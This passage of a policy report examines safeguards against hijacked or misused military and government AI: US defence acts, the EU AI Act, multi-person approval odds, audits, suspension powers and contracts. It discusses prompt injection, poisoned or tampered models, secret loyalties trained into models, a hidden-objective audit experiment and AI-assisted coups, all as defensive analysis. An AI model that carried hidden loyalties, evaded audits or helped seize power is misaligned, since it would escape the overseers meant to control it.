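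The American defence act for 2025 states as policy that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it sets no penalty for breaching that policy.

### What the American defence acts require

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and on autonomous weapons the recent acts mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Under the 2024 act, the department must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons. The 2025 act added yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the review required by the directive. That act also ordered a department-wide security policy for AI, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models, and security requirements for contractors.

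These duties are binding, and the Pentagon cannot repeal them. But they leave the required level of human judgment to the directive, which the department can rewrite. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often in future, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A policy that officials can revise quickly is useful when weapons change this fast, but a leader who wants to misuse the weapons can also remove it easily.

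The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop its attack and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help investigators tell a hijacking from an error. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

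The committee still wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its nuclear ban does not cover AI that helps to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use. Like the Biden–Xi promise, the committee's ban also does not cover false warnings that deceive a president.

None of these provisions was law by mid-November. The House had passed its own version in July and the Senate had not taken up the committee's draft, although staff were negotiating a compromise. The bills expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee. The provisions may well return, though the president could veto them.

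### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's hijacked targeting system would therefore fall outside it, even if a private company had built the system. If a civilian ministry used the same model to assess benefit claims, the Act would cover that use.

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" civilian systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk list includes many systems for public benefits, policing, asylum, courts and critical infrastructure. It does not include systems that score companies' bids for public contracts, so the requirement would probably not cover Albania's planned procurement system even if Albania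 were in the EU.

EU lawmakers have postponed the duty, which will apply to most of the listed uses from December 2027. Developers will usually check their own compliance. A regulator could still use the Act against a ministry's supplier that had ignored prompt injection.

### Two-person approval

Under a two-person rule, nobody can release a dangerous order alone. American missile crews work this way, and the AI Act has a civilian version. When a high-risk system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

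The rule works because officials check the order separately. Suppose three officials review an order and any two can approve it. Each mistakes a false order for a genuine one 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two make this mistake is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The officials would therefore approve 2.8% of false orders.

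If all three approvers rely on one corrupted briefing, they may all believe it or all reject it. The rule can then fail 10% of the time, as often as a single official would. The table also includes a case in which one approver is a plotter who always says yes, while the others still judge independently.

| Rule | Independent approvers | One shared briefing | One approver is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
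| One approver | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Two of two | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officials is weaker protection than requiring it from both of two, because a hijacker has more people to try to deceive or recruit. But the two-of-three rule still works when one official is ill or on a plane. If each official is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a two-of-two rule blocks genuine orders 19% of the time and a two-of-three rule only 2.8%. A government might reasonably use two of three for moving a battalion and require everyone's approval for orders where a mistake would be worse than a delay.

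To be independent, the people who approve an order need different sources of information and different bosses. If a president can dismiss anyone who refuses, as Nixon did during Watergate, requiring a second signature may only delay him.

Davidson and colleagues propose two ways to divide control of large groups of autonomous weapons. In one, several people would have to approve a group's orders, bigger changes to its objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. In the other, each junior officer would control a small group of weapons, so a general could use many of them only through human subordinates. The second arrangement is closer to how armies already work and keeps more people who could refuse an order.

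The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make it harder to divide control in this way. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* says the department hopes to name a commander for nomination by early January and is asking Congress for special purchasing powers. Congress could grant those powers on the condition that several people must approve any large operation.

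### Reports and audits

Incident reports let investigators connect events that look trivial on their own. If an agent misreads one document in each of 200 offices, each office may blame an ordinary error. A central team with all 200 reports could find that the documents contained the same sentence.

Both chambers of Congress have proposed that the Pentagon keep records of AI incidents. The House bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and the Senate draft would set up a repository that includes near misses. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee paired its programme with a framework for deploying AI models faster. Faster deployment will probably produce more incidents to report.

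Incident reporting is usually too slow to stop an unauthorised order, and mainly protects the office the hijacker would have attacked next. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, suppliers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California's law on the largest AI developers, in force since January 2026, also allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

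Auditors are slower still, and most can only recommend changes. Their value depends on how much they can inspect and who can dismiss them. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with access to its training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor who is only allowed to chat with a ministry's AI system is therefore unlikely to find a secret loyalty.

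In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to test autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office might do little of this testing.

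### Who could suspend a system

The people best placed to stop a hijacked system quickly usually have the least political independence.

| Who | What they can do | How quickly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the system | Switch it off | Minutes, with authority given in advance | They have to notice the hijacking |
| Minister or defence secretary | Order everyone to stop using it | Hours | May be deceived, or may be the plotter |
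| Court | Block its use while a case continues | Days or weeks; sometimes one day | Someone has to know about the system and sue |
| EU regulator, for high-risk civilian systems | Order corrections or withdrawal | Up to 15 working days after finding a breach | No power over purely military systems |
| Legislature | Demand records, cut off money, change the law | Weeks to months | Needs a majority, and sometimes enough votes to override a veto |

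Courts can act fast. In January 2017 a judge blocked deportations under the travel ban the day after Trump signed it. But the people stranded at airports knew what had happened to them, and few outsiders would know about a secret military AI system. Dutch campaigners sued in 2018 over SyRI, a program that searched government data for signs of welfare fraud, and the government stopped using it after they won in February 2020.

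American judges are also reluctant to interfere in military operations. In the summer of 1973 a federal judge ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia, and an appeals court suspended his order within days. Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court restored it on 4 August, but his colleagues overruled him the same day. The bombing ended on 15 August because Congress had cut off funding from that date.

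Congress can use the same power over AI, though it is a blunt one. Under the temporary budget in force until 11 December 2026, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes. This delays weapons the Pentagon has not begun to develop, but it does not stop a hijacked system already in service.

Legislators need to find out about a system before they can stop it. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, apart from routine moves such as training. A deployment he never ordered would probably be discovered by then, although the troops would already be abroad. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has made oversight of the Pentagon and its contracts a priority. But Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information on their work, and to cooperate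 with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP's $350 Billion, Coons Says*. A contractor worried about its next contract might then give Congress less complete answers.

### Contracts

A government has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can insist on the right to approve every update, inspect training records and be told of any break-in within hours. If the contract lacks these terms, adding them may take months of negotiation or have to wait until the contract is up for renewal.

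Davidson and colleagues also want contracts to limit the government. They argued in April 2025 that such limits are hard to remove because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has since weakened that argument. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, but it could ban the company and use competitors' models. The government can escape a limit that only one supplier insists on by switching suppliers, while a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

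### Two sets of proposals

Banerjee and Aarne mainly want to stop secret or unauthorised changes to AI models, and they think the government is best placed to protect against them. They propose attack exercises that would begin with one or two volunteer companies. By the third year, the government could require every leading developer with large federal contracts to take part. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The results were bad enough to prompt reforms that eventually led to US Cyber Command.

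They also propose voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect a developer against about ten professionals with $1 million, and the highest against a state that commits 1,000 people and close to $1 billion over several years. Developers and intelligence agencies would exchange warnings through a shared centre, and legal protection would let competitors discuss attacks without breaking antitrust law. Three new research programmes would study how to detect corrupted models, secure the computers used for training, and work safely with models that might be corrupted.

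Davidson and colleagues treat the government and the developer as possible attackers. If a president ordered his staff to train a military model to obey only him, the change might count as authorised, and a security standard might then protect it from tampering. Their proposed rules would forbid such training, bar government AI from serving a party's interests, and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. Auditors would check the model, the training code and the code's full edit history for secret loyalties. Different teams would control different stages of training.

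Both plans include model fingerprints, divided permissions and attack tests, but they conflict mildly over secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the test results so that enemies could not use them, while Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all major parties to see how well the safeguards work. A government could do both by giving the classified results to members of the relevant committees.

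Governments and companies have adopted parts of both plans, though not always because of them. The table is based on public information, so it may omit classified programmes.

| Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|
| Government attack exercises | CAISI tests AI agents, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has a programme to attack battlefield AI; no known intelligence-led exercises against developers |
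| Security standards | Voluntary guidance on AI agents from NIST and other agencies, but not the three levels |
| Information sharing | The White House proposed a centre in 2025, but for industries that use AI, not for its developers |
| Research programmes | TrojAI came earlier and has ended; DARPA's work covers part of the subject |
| Rules for legitimate use | Some company rules; a Senate draft on human control of weapons |
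| Audits for secret loyalties | Experiments, but no American legal duty |
| Shared oversight | Reports to Congress; no public rule that several people must approve orders to autonomous weapons |
| Several suppliers | Three companies' models on GenAI.mil; this does not show who supplies AI for weapons |

One company rule, set by Anthropic, is that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. The rule is in the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, which it published in January 2026. But Anthropic wrote the document for its general models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, so the rule may not apply to a version made for an army.

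Governments have made more progress on protecting AI from outsiders than on restraining their own leaders. This is unsurprising, since the leaders would have to propose or accept the restraints. Davidson and colleagues hope politicians will agree to such limits while nobody knows who will hold power when AI becomes able to help with a coup. A change of majority in Congress might be such a moment, because each party can imagine the other in control.

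### Is approval too slow?

Checking orders would delay troop deployments only slightly. The Army's rapid-response force trains to send its first soldiers within 18 hours. If three officials checked an order one after another and each took 20 minutes, they would add an hour. Most deployments take days or weeks, and officials could do much of the checking while the troops pack.

Missile defence may require a faster decision. Michael told the senators that he hopes a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile releases decoys. Three people could not read a briefing and confirm it with an independent source in that time.

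They could instead approve limits in advance, such as what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The weapon would store the signed limits and act within them without further approval. A hijacker who got in during that period could still fire within the limits, so the limits should be narrow and expire soon. Allowing attacks only on missiles reduces the danger but does not remove it. In 2003, Patriot batteries assigned to stop missiles shot down friendly aircraft.

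The difficult cases are those that leave only minutes to decide, such as when a drone finds a rocket launcher that may soon drive away. A second officer at another headquarters, with a separate view of the target, might be able to confirm the attack in time. To judge whether this check is worth the delay, armies could measure in exercises how often targets escape and how often the second officer catches a mistake.

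Governments should decide in advance which tasks can be done without approval. Otherwise a hijacker could invent an emergency and persuade a frightened official to waive the checks.
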